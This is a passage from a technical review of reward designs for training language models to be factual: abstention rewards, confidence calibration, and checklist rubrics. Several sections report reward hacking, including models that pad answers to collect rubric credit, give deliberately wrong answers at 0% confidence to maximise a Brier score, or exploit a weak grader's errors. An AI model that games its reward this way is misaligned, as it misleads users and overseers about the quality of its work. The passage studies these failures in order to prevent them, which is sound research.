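| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | Fixed at 0 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | Adaptive | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
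| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | Fixed at 0 | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | Adaptive | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, search without example searches | Fixed at 0.05 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, search without example searches | Adaptive | 45.9% | 29.5% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, search after example searches | Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, search after example searches | Adaptive | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

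The last two rows are the clearest evidence of a better trade-off, because the adaptive reward gave about four points more right answers with nearly the same share of errors. On Natural Questions, the adaptive reward raised the shares of both right and wrong answers, so which reward is better depends on how heavily errors count. When the share of wrong answers is subtracted from the share of right ones, the adaptive reward scores 26.0 points for Llama, against 23.4 for the fixed reward, but only 2.1 for Qwen, against 6.8. Gao and colleagues tested both models on four question sets, and the adaptive reward scores higher in seven of the eight comparisons.

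Their reward can also encourage guessing. If the model has a 10% chance of being right on each attempt, a group of eight answers contains at least one right answer 57% of the time. In those groups, an abstention scores no higher than an error, even though the model is usually wrong.

*TIAR* makes a smaller change. It keeps rewards of 1, 0 and −1 and calculates the usual advantages, then adds $1 - 2\hat{p}$ to the advantage of each abstention, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of right answers among the group's attempts. An abstention's advantage rises by 1 if every attempt failed and falls by 1 if every attempt succeeded. The threshold therefore stays at 50%, but the model has a stronger incentive to answer above it and abstain below it. Changing the reward instead would shift the group's mean and weaken the advantage of rare right answers on hard questions. When the researchers tried this, average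 accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this method had a higher harmonic mean of abstention precision and recall than the fixed reward on only 17 of 31 datasets, and accuracy was almost unchanged. Much of the difference may be noise, because the results come from a single run of 20 updates, and adding only 0.3 times the adjustment did worse than adding all or none of it.

None of these methods can get a model to answer again once it has stopped answering entirely, because a group made up only of abstentions produces no training signal, whatever reward the method sets. The adjustment in *TIAR* also requires at least one attempted answer.

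### Rewarding accurate confidence instead of abstention

Another repair is to require an answer and a confidence score for every training question. After training, the developer chooses a threshold, and the system withholds any answer with a confidence below it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models this way with the reward

$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. The subtracted term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected score is best when the stated probability equals the true one. For an answer with a 25% chance of being right, stating 90% confidence earns −0.36 on average, while stating 25% earns 0.06. If an answer's chance of being right is $q$, stating that confidence earns $q^2$ on average, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most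 likely to be right.

The model always answers, so no factor of $p(1-p)$ shrinks the training signal. The gradient with respect to the stated confidence $c$ is $2(q - c)$, which is zero only when $c$ equals $q$, the probability that the answer is correct.

With the Brier score alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, so training also needs a reward for right answers. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with the Brier score alone, accuracy fell to zero. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, can create the same incentive even with a reward for right answers, because its penalties have no upper limit. In a toy task that required guessing the next draw from a random process, a model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic score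 worked nearly as well as the Brier score.

Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier score. With equal weights, raising the chance of a right answer from 0% to 10% adds only 0.01 to the expected reward. Doubling the weight on correctness increases that gain to 0.11. Damani and colleagues use equal weights, as does *RL-ARC* (2026).

Equal weights still worked well in practice. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the relevant paragraphs. They used GRPO without a KL penalty or division by the standard deviation. The table compares three rewards on HotpotQA and six other tests not used in training.

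| Reward | Accuracy: HotpotQA, other tests | Expected calibration error: HotpotQA, other tests | Chance that a right answer has the higher confidence: HotpotQA, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 63.0%, 53.9% | 0.37, 0.46 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Right or wrong, with 0.5 for abstaining | 62.1%, 54% | 0.31, 0.35 | 0.61, 0.59 |
| Right or wrong, minus Brier score | 62.1%, 56.2% | 0.03, 0.21 | 0.69, 0.68 |

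The Brier reward greatly improved calibration with little change in accuracy. The prompt alone doesn't explain the improvement, because asking the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The comparison with the abstention reward is less fair, because the researchers told that model never to abstain during the test and asked it for confidence scores that it had not learned to give. The benefit varies by model. For Qwen3-8B, calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

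Che and colleagues tested whether confidence training avoids the collapse they had seen. They used the same mix of trivia questions and weighted correctness twice as heavily as the Brier score. The share of easy questions with confidence above the 82% threshold rose from 47% to about 80% in three runs of the 1.5B model, and reached 98% in the single 7B run. The confidence came from a small layer added to read the model's internal activations, so these runs don't test confidence stated in words.

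A developer can change the threshold without retraining the model. For example, they could set it to 99%, the level implied by the penalty that Mohamadi and colleagues suggest for medical diagnosis. A threshold that high is useful only if the model can distinguish a 99% chance of being right from a 90% chance. On the six tests outside its training data, the model trained by Damani and colleagues had an average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, which is much too large to make that distinction.

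## How do rubrics for long answers trade accuracy against completeness?

A model that gets a short question either answers or abstains. In a long answer it makes that choice for every claim, so it can avoid errors by leaving things out without ever saying "I don't know". A reward that only penalises unsupported claims encourages these omissions, while one that only counts the points covered encourages extra doubtful claims, which it doesn't penalise.

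### Rewarding support, coverage or both

*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in one experiment. The researchers used GRPO to train two small models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on 4,000 prompts, half of which came with a document to answer from. For each model, they changed only the reward and kept the prompts, sampling settings and AI judges the same, so the reward is the most likely cause of large differences between the trained versions.

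Each prompt had a checklist of required and optional points. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote one, and a third model merged the two into a list of at most 25 points. An AI grader then judged support and coverage. Support, $G$, is 1 if the answer contains no unsupported or contradicted sentence and 0 otherwise. Coverage, $C$, depends on how many of the $r_t$ required points and $o_t$ optional points the answer includes:

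$$C = \begin{cases} 0.8\,\dfrac{r_c}{r_t} & \text{if } r_c < r_t \\[2ex] 0.8 + 0.2\,\dfrac{o_c}{o_t} & \text{if } r_c = r_t \end{cases}$$

Here $r_c$ and $o_c$ are the numbers of required and optional points the answer covers. Optional points add nothing to the score until the answer covers every required one. With five required and five optional points, an answer that covers four required points and all the optional ones scores 0.64, while one that covers only the five required points scores 0.80.

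Two of the rewards include generic signs of a good answer. $F$ is the number of supported sentences, and $R$ is 1 if an AI judge, told not to focus on factuality, prefers the answer to one from the starting model. The table shows the share of fully supported answers and the average coverage, each averaged over two judges and four tests. It also gives results on two kinds of task outside training. CL-bench uses checklists to grade answers based on a supplied text, and in creative writing a judge compares each answer with one from a fixed model.

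| Reward | Qwen: fully supported, coverage | Qwen: factual sentences per answer | Qwen: CL-bench, creative writing | DeepSeek: fully supported, coverage | DeepSeek: CL-bench, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.214, 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.126, 0.208 | 0.206, 0.364 | 0.064, 0.046 |
| $G$ | 0.412, 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.090, 0.108 | 0.512, 0.163 | 0.017, 0.016 |
| $G + 0.1\ln(1+F) + 0.1R$ | 0.308, 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.131, 0.206 | 0.496, 0.223 | 0.025, 0.024 |
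| $0.5G + 0.5C$ | 0.258, 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.135, 0.180 | 0.499, 0.457 | 0.075, 0.028 |
| $0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1R$ | 0.273, 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.136, 0.292 | 0.382, 0.461 | 0.095, 0.058 |
| $C$ | 0.097, 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.159, 0.376 | 0.149, 0.528 | 0.092, 0.056 |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled Qwen's share of fully supported answers but lowered coverage. Rewarding coverage alone raised coverage but lowered that share. Only the soft combination of support, coverage and preference improved both models over their untrained versions on every reported measure. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend it, though for DeepSeek the simpler reward $0.5G + 0.5C$ kept far more support at almost the same coverage.

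The differences between neighbouring rows are uncertain because the paper reports neither the number of seeds nor error bars, and because its per-test results for DeepSeek disagree with its summary, which is the source of the table above. The per-test results imply that the rows for $G$ and for $G$ with generic terms should swap places. They also give an average of 0.45 for support under the soft combination, while the summary gives 0.38. In either set of figures, the two rewards without a checklist cut DeepSeek's coverage by more than a third.

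About 70% of Qwen's drop in coverage under the support reward, from 0.459 to 0.334, comes from one of the four tests, which asks for biographies from memory. Qwen's coverage on that test fell from 0.39 to below 0.05 under every reward, including the one for coverage alone, so the overall drop overstates the support reward's effect. Average coverage on the other three tests fell from 0.48 to 0.43 with the support reward, but rose to 0.65 with the soft combination and 0.71 with coverage alone. The trade-off is clearest on FACTS Grounding, which tests answers drawn from a supplied document. The support reward raised Qwen's share of fully supported answers on that test from 44% to 81%, but the average answer shrank from 9.5 factual sentences to 4.6 and coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.43.

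These results also come from runs with a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge. The researchers added it because answers became much shorter within a few updates in early DeepSeek runs with the support reward. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same problem and tests two bonuses to prevent it. The first rewarded answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's. It barely increased the number of claims, perhaps because the original model's long answers contained so many errors that the judge kept choosing the short ones. The second rewarded answers for matching the original model's number of claims, which made them longer but somewhat less accurate.

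Counting claims has the same weakness as recall at $K$, because any supported claim raises the score. In the Qwen runs, the generic terms raised the number of factual sentences from 11.7 to 19.9, above the untrained model's 16.0, but coverage stayed below the untrained model's level. A checklist specifies the facts the reader needed, so the grader can check for them.

### More sentences, more chances of error

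Support may have fallen under the coverage reward mostly because the model wrote more, rather than because it became less accurate. If each factual sentence has probability $q$ of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with $n$ such sentences is fully supported with probability $q^n$. At $q = 0.95$, that is 60% for 10 sentences and 16% for 36.

Solving the formula for $q$ using Qwen's averages gives about 0.91 before training, 0.93 after training on support alone and 0.94 after training on coverage alone. These estimates are crude because errors cluster and the four tests differ, but they agree with Wang and colleagues' observation that the support of individual claims changed much less during training than the other two measures. The coverage-trained model's factual precision may therefore be no worse than the original model's, but its answers still contain more false sentences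 because they contain more sentences overall.

Under the all-or-nothing verdict, one unsupported sentence also loses an answer the whole support reward, so adding more unsupported sentences does not lower it further. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a graded alternative, which uses the share of claims that are supported and adds terms for detail and relevance. The experiment by Wang and colleagues did not include a reward of that kind, so its "soft" combinations are less strict about how support and coverage add up, but still score support itself as all or nothing.

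### Why checklists reward inclusion

A checklist score measures recall, or how much of the wanted content appears in an answer. Mahmoud and colleagues found that medical rubrics in RubricHub, a public collection of AI-written rubrics, mostly reward recall. They used an AI classifier to sort 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. The table shows how often answers met each type of criterion before and after Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on such rubrics with a strong grader.

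| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists particular items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has the right style or tone | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Leaves out something specified | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
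| Contains no incorrect statement | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Half the weight goes to facts. One criterion, for example, requires a statement that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, and a model can't meet it with a false statement. But a criterion like this doesn't apply to the rest of the answer. Only 3.6% of the weight depends on the whole answer being correct.

The gains were also largest on the criteria that are easiest to meet. The share of disclaimer criteria met rose by 35 percentage points, topic criteria by 23, and specific-fact criteria by 13.

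Three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, while factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The factual correctness score depends on the number of errors in an answer. One or two errors score 5, and three or four score 3, so a longer answer with the same error rate scores lower. The correlations within each prompt fit that explanation. As a model met more presence criteria during training, its answers contained more claims (correlation 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the error rate was unrelated (−0.01). Meeting more absence criteria was associated with a slightly lower error rate (−0.12).

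Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational, and they trained each configuration only once. They report smaller declines on HealthBench prompts, where factual correctness fell by 0.42 points. HealthBench's own rubrics, which they note give more weight (22.5%) to absence criteria, can't explain the smaller decline, because the model had trained on the same RubricHub criteria in both cases and the judges who gave these ratings saw no rubric. A proper test has to change the balance of the training reward.

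### Adding a precision term

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Eat Your Precision*, training the same model on the same medical prompts with the standard coverage reward and with several repairs. The simplest repair was to add two criteria to every rubric, that every part of the answer be necessary and that every claim be correct. Another was to have an AI model raise the weights of the existing absence criteria. A third was to write new criteria during training by comparing the model's answers with the original model's.

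Their own method, FORK, leaves the coverage score alone and adds a separate measure of precision. A grading model splits the answer into $n$ units, each roughly a sentence, and decides whether each unit is factually correct ($C_i = 1$) and necessary ($N_i = 1$). The reward is the F-score of precision $P$ and coverage $\mathit{Rec}$:

$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i C_i \qquad \text{reward} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,\mathit{Rec}}{\beta^2 P + \mathit{Rec}}$$

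With $\beta = 1$ this is the harmonic mean, and a larger $\beta$ weights coverage more heavily. Precision here is stricter than factual precision, because a true sentence that no criterion requires lowers it.

To judge necessity, the grader matches sentences to criteria. Each criterion has one credit, split equally among the sentences that address it. If only one sentence explains when to call a doctor, it gets the full credit for that criterion. If four sentences all recommend fluids, each gets a quarter. The grader then sets a minimum credit for the answer, and sentences below it count as unnecessary. This rule penalizes repetition rather harshly. With a minimum of one half, all four sentences about fluids would count as unnecessary, although the reader needs one of them.

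The table gives results on held-out medical prompts, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge, without seeing the rubric, preferred the trained model to the original.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Length in characters | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Coverage, with two generic criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
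| Coverage, with heavier absence criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 9,106 | 8.5% |
| Coverage, with criteria added during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 8,736 | 10.6% |
| Overall preference over the original model | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% |
| F-score, with necessity judged directly | 33.8% | 47.7% | 4,312 | 44.0% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

The repairs within the checklist hardly helped. The best of them reached a win rate of 10.6%, against 68.0% for FORK. This is strong evidence that adding a sentence such as "every claim is correct and supported" to the rubric is not enough, likely because the incentive is too small. A medical rubric in this collection has about 26 criteria, so two more add little to the total, and an answer that already contains an error has lost the correctness criterion and can add more errors without further penalty. In FORK, every added sentence changes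 the denominator, so each false or needless sentence lowers the reward.

Without that penalty, the coverage-trained model kept going after it had answered a question about whether allergies cause coughing. It signed off with "Stay well!", then began again with "Additional Note", "Detailed Information" and "Detailed Medication Guidance", repeating much of the same advice until it hit the length limit.

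FORK's gain in factual accuracy is more modest than its win rate suggests. The judge's average rating for factual correctness was 4.90 for the original model, 3.77 after training on coverage and 4.81 after FORK. FORK avoided that drop while raising completeness from 4.83 to 5.73, but it did not make the answers more accurate than the original model's. The win rate also reflects brevity, since the judge was instructed to mark down padding. Training with a reward for overall preference and no checklist score produced nearly the same win rate. FORK's main advantage over that reward was higher coverage, 32.5% against 27.5%.

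How the reward averages precision and coverage also affects the results. When Ryu and colleagues replaced the harmonic mean with a plain average, precision rose to 55.3% but coverage fell to 26.2%, because the model could make up for poor coverage with high precision. With $\beta = 1.25$, coverage was 35.8%, the same as under the standard reward, and answers were less than half as long. Raising $\beta$ to 2 lowered precision further without improving coverage.

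The standard reward did less harm on science prompts, where its win rate was 38.6% and FORK raised this to 61.5%. On ResearchQA, a separate set of scholarly questions, FORK had a higher win rate (67.1% against 16.1%) but lower coverage (58.9% against 64.4%). A developer whose users want an exhaustive survey might reasonably prefer the coverage reward there.

### How minor points make up for an essential one

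FORK and the analysis by Mahmoud and colleagues focus on what coverage leaves out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* examines the total score, in which easy points can make up for a missed essential one.

The researchers checked this incentive before any training. They edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions and recorded how the reward, on a scale of 0 to 100, changed. Naming a checklist item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the answer's key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase shifted it, and recommending a needless test did not measurably lower it. An answer could therefore score higher after losing its most important advice if it also named one more checklist item.

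Their remedy was to give credit only for complete groups of criteria, with two to five groups per prompt. If the groups are $I_1$ to $I_K$, with $q_i = 1$ when the answer complies with criterion $i$, the reward is

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i \in I_k} |w_i|$$

Grouping criteria so that they earn credit only together changes how much each one is worth. Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria, each worth 0.2 in a sum, and three of them are grouped so that meeting all three earns 0.6 and meeting fewer earns nothing. If the model meets each of the other two in the group 30% of the time, independently, reliably meeting the third adds only $0.6 \times 0.3^2 \approx 0.05$ on average, well below the original 0.2. If it meets each of them 90% of the time, the third adds 0.49, more than double the original value.

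The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a short description and ends the description with a condition that voids the group, such as delaying urgent care. The table compares the medical results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three training runs. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
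|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with critical criteria weighted three times as heavily | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
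| ProRubric, with everything in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

The grouped version beat the sum by 8.9 points, but strictness doesn't seem to be the reason, because versions with partial credit or a single overall score did just as well. In all of these versions, no criterion adds to the score on its own.

Changing the weights failed here, as it did in the experiment by Ryu and colleagues. Appropriateness didn't improve even though the reweighted version also removed credit for duplicates and formatting. Shortening answers by 42% barely helped either. This doesn't contradict the results from FORK, which also produced shorter answers, because a length limit doesn't specify what to cut.

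Grouping only partly solves the problem. In medicine, every version still scored far below the untrained model on appropriateness, because the reward adds up across groups and so adding material still earns credit. In science, grouping without rewording recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. The science criteria are met only if an answer derives results rather than mentioning them, and the researchers suggest that requiring many such criteria to be met together overburdens the grader.

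The experiment doesn't measure factual accuracy directly, because an answer can be inappropriate without containing a false statement. Its grader was also an AI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but its agreement with physicians (0.62 on a balanced measure) was close to their agreement with one another (0.65). The same arithmetic of substitution applies to factual tasks where one fact matters more than the rest.

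### Comparing the rules on one example

Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever. The rubric has one essential point, when to seek emergency care, and four minor ones, all with equal weight. Four answers differ as follows:

- The brief answer gives the essential point and two minor ones, with no false sentences.
- The padded answer gives all four minor points but not the essential one, with no false sentences.
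- The thorough answer gives all five points in ten sentences, one of which is false.
- The evasive answer is one true sentence that meets no criterion.

For the grouped rule, the essential point shares a group with the two minor points that the brief answer covers.

| Rule | Brief | Padded | Thorough | Evasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only: 1 if every sentence is true | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
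| Sum: share of criteria met | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Average of support and the sum | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Product: share of criteria met × share of sentences true | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Harmonic mean of the same two shares | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Gate on truth: the sum, but 0 if any sentence is false | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gate on the essential point: the sum, but 0 if it is missing | 0.60 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
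| Grouped criteria | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Only the last two rules rank the brief answer above the padded one. The product and the harmonic mean, like the product of safety and helpfulness that some developers use for sensitive requests, stop a model from neglecting either factor. They don't stop it from making up for a missing essential point with minor ones in the coverage score. A sum can also protect the essential point, but only if that point weighs more than all the minor points that could replace it combined. If the essential point has a weight of 5 and each of the others has a weight of 1, the brief answer scores 0.78 and the padded one 0.44. In a rubric of 26 criteria, tripling one weight is far from enough.

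Truth gates have the opposite weakness. A thorough answer with a single false sentence scores no higher than an evasive one, so a model that can't yet write ten true sentences in a row learns to write fewer. Wang and colleagues report that multiplying coverage by their all-or-nothing support verdict worked as badly outside the training tasks as rewarding support alone, though they give no figures.

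Strict rules also produce more ties. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* put all criteria into one group, every answer earned the same reward in about two thirds of the sampled sets of answers, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from. Finer scores avoid ties but introduce a hidden weighting. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a grader's scores may separate good answers from bad ones more widely on some criteria than on others. If the score rises from 0.4 to 0.6 when an answer meets one criterion and from 0.1 to 0.9 when it meets another, the second has four times the influence under equal weights. Rounding every score to yes or no removes this imbalance but brings back the ties.

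Groups can also roughly show how criteria depend on one another. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) replaces the flat list with a graph of dependencies. An answer that recommends the wrong drug could then lose credit for explaining how to take it, while its unrelated advice would keep its credit. But a person or a model has to work out the dependencies for every prompt.

No rule in the table both protects the essential point and lowers the score for the false sentence without reducing it to zero. Multiplying the grouped score by the share of true sentences would do both, giving 0.60, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.00, but none of these experiments tried it. This method would still count a false drug dose and a false publication date as equal errors, unless the rubric writer had made the dose a criterion.

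## What happens when the rubric or its grader gets the facts wrong?

Every rule for combining criteria relies on each criterion being factually correct and on the grader being able to tell whether an answer meets it. But a rubric writer may require a claim that is false or that the evidence doesn't support, and a more careful grader then only enforces the mistake more reliably. The grader may also lack the knowledge or tools to check a sound criterion, and in that case a better grader does help.

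### Criteria that reward unsupported claims

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written rubrics on questions that the supplied evidence can't settle. In one case, the evidence came from a 2022 review of ivermectin for COVID-19. The review found no trials of whether the drug prevents infection, and only very uncertain evidence about its effect on hospital patients. The answer still had to give the chance that ivermectin prevents these outcomes as a single percentage, to one decimal place and without hedging.

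A Claude Sonnet model wrote a 100-point rubric that gave 20 points for stating that a drug had a 0.0% probability of preventing infection, on the grounds that no trials existed. It gave another 30 for stating a single number without hedging. An answer that asserted 0.0% scored 100, while an honest answer explaining that the probability couldn't be determined from the evidence scored 36. The rubric treated a lack of evidence that the drug works as evidence that it doesn't, and training on it would reward a policy for making the same mistake.

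The benchmark contains 169 tasks whose honest answer is that the evidence doesn't settle the question. In some, the documents lack the necessary information. In others, credible sources conflict, the question has a false premise, or it asks for a complete list that nobody could compile. Each task has a certificate listing what an honest answer may claim, must not claim and must acknowledge. The benchmark also has 48 control tasks that look similar but have answers.

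The model that writes the rubric receives the question and the documents but not the certificate, and its prompt doesn't mention that a question might be unanswerable. A second model then writes an answer meant to score well, and a third uses the rubric to grade that answer and a prepared honest one. Finally, a verifier checks the second model's answer against the certificate. The rubric fails if that answer violates the certificate and still scores at least as high as the honest one.

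Qin and colleagues tested eleven rubric-writing models on 150 of the tasks. The failure rate ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. On a stress set of 45 tasks, chosen because at least two of three reference models had failed on them, the rate ranged from 36% to 98%. When the researchers turned the certificates into rubrics, none of the 45 failed, so someone who knows where the evidence stops can grade these tasks properly. However, the verifier relied on the same certificates, so this comparison can't reveal mistakes in them.

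Rubrics from three Claude models failed on 52% to 60% of the tasks where the documents lacked the evidence to answer the question and 16% to 24% of those where sources conflicted, but on none of those where the documents contradicted the question's premise. Chance also affected whether a rubric failed. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 tasks in the stress set, 27 tasks got a mix of failing and sound rubrics.

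### How far to trust the failure rates

The failure rates depend heavily on the verifier. Qin and colleagues took 45 rubrics written by Claude Opus 5, kept the answers and scores fixed, and changed only the model that checked the answers against the certificates. The failure rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5 as verifier, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini and GPT each flagged every answer that Opus flagged, and many more.

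It isn't clear which verifier is right. One of the benchmark's authors rated 40 answers without seeing the verdicts and agreed with an Opus verifier on 38, but those were different answers. Opus also produced the main results, so the range of 8% to 26% could be too low.

However, the main test uses answers written to beat the rubric, which is more demanding than ordinary sampling. In a small trial, a model that never saw the rubric wrote five answers to each of 18 questions from the stress set. For 13 questions, at least one answer was honest, and the top-scoring answer never violated the certificate. For the other five, no answer was honest, so no rubric could have selected one. Reinforcement learning probably falls between these two conditions, because the policy doesn't read the rubric but training pushes it towards whatever scores well. Qin and colleagues did not train a policy on these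 rubrics, so their effect on a trained model is unknown.

### Honesty guidance and needless abstention

The simplest remedy is to tell the rubric writer to value honesty. Qin and colleagues added a general instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence and penalise overclaiming, again without hinting that the question might be unanswerable. The table shows failure rates on the stress set.

| Rubric writer | Neutral prompt | With honesty guidance |
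|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67% | 49% |

The rate fell for all three models, but only Sonnet 5's drop was statistically significant, and only before correcting for the three comparisons. Across the three models, failures fell from 31 to 20 on tasks with insufficient evidence, but only from 27 to 23 on tasks with conflicting sources.

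Guidance like this could also lead rubric writers to reward the answer "the evidence is insufficient" when the evidence is adequate. The control tasks could detect that, but the researchers ran them on neutral rubrics from three Claude models, not on the guided rubrics. The neutral rubrics ranked the correct answer above both a needless abstention and a confident wrong answer in all 144 cases.

That result is weaker than it looks because a generic rubric that favoured decisive answers and penalised hedging made neither error in 36 control cases, despite failing on 64% of the stress set. Passing the controls therefore shows that a rubric doesn't reward non-answers indiscriminately, but the controls are too easy to reveal a mild bias towards abstaining. It remains unclear whether honesty guidance causes over-abstention.

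### Generated criteria on ordinary questions

AI-written criteria can also mislead a grader when nobody is trying to exploit them. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models pick the best of several answers, with and without a rubric written from the question alone. On the factuality questions in RewardBench 2, Qwen3-8B chose correctly 52.2% of the time without a rubric and 43.1% with rubrics from a model trained to write them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model, fell from 69.1% to 65.0% when it used its own rubrics.

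The same rubrics raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy on precise instruction following from 45.0% to 56.7%. A likely reason for the difference is that instruction-following questions state their own requirements, while the facts needed to grade a factual answer aren't in the question. This fits the earlier finding that AI-written checklists worked about as well as human-written ones only when the AI had seen a reference answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a test on 1,147 difficult comparisons in which replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones improved accuracy by an average of 27%.

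### Sound criteria that the grader can't check

A specific criterion can supply a fact that the grader doesn't know. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had three AI graders score pairs of medical answers, one correct and one containing an error. Results varied widely between graders with a generic rubric, and varied less when the criteria named the expected facts. The researchers then removed the fact-checking criteria from the specific rubrics. On the hardest errors, the chance that the correct answer scored higher, counting a tie as half, fell from 0.79 to 0.66. Ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

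But rubric writers can only name facts they anticipate. Farrow and colleagues inserted single errors into otherwise unchanged answers from three medical benchmarks, including the physician-written HealthBench. The scores often stayed the same, including in one example where the error made a dose a hundred times too high. Clinical reviewers checked a sample of the HealthBench errors, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Adding criteria for known types of error and checking answers against retrieved documents each caught some of the errors, but both methods also flagged some of the original answers.

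Graders also misapply criteria they could check just by reading the answer. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted about 53,000 cases in which a training grader gave credit and all three frontier models on their panel withheld it. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of the criterion, in 35% the grader credited something the answer had not stated, and in the rest it accepted a related but different claim. Strong models make such mistakes too. In an example from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro credited English output although the criterion required Chinese.

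Training can amplify these errors, because a policy that earns credit for near misses will produce more of them. Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that a policy had newly learned to satisfy, according to its own grader. With GPT-4o-mini as grader, the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

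The runs in each subject differed only in the grader, so the grader is the likely cause, though each setup was run only once. During the second half of training, the medical policy trained with the weaker grader lost a quarter of its gains on HealthBench, while the one trained with the stronger grader kept improving. *Judging the Judges* (2026) also found that changing the judge under a fixed rubric meaningfully changes the trained policy. But even a strong grader can't make up for a rubric that neglects factual accuracy.

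### Judges with search and other tools

A judge that can look things up can catch errors about facts it doesn't already know. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) inserted factual errors into one of two long answers and asked judges to pick the better one. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o picked the right answer 63% of the time without web search and 81% with it. With a detailed prompt that had the judge write its own answer first, it was right 78% of the time without search and 80% with it. Human annotators averaged 77%, excluding ties.

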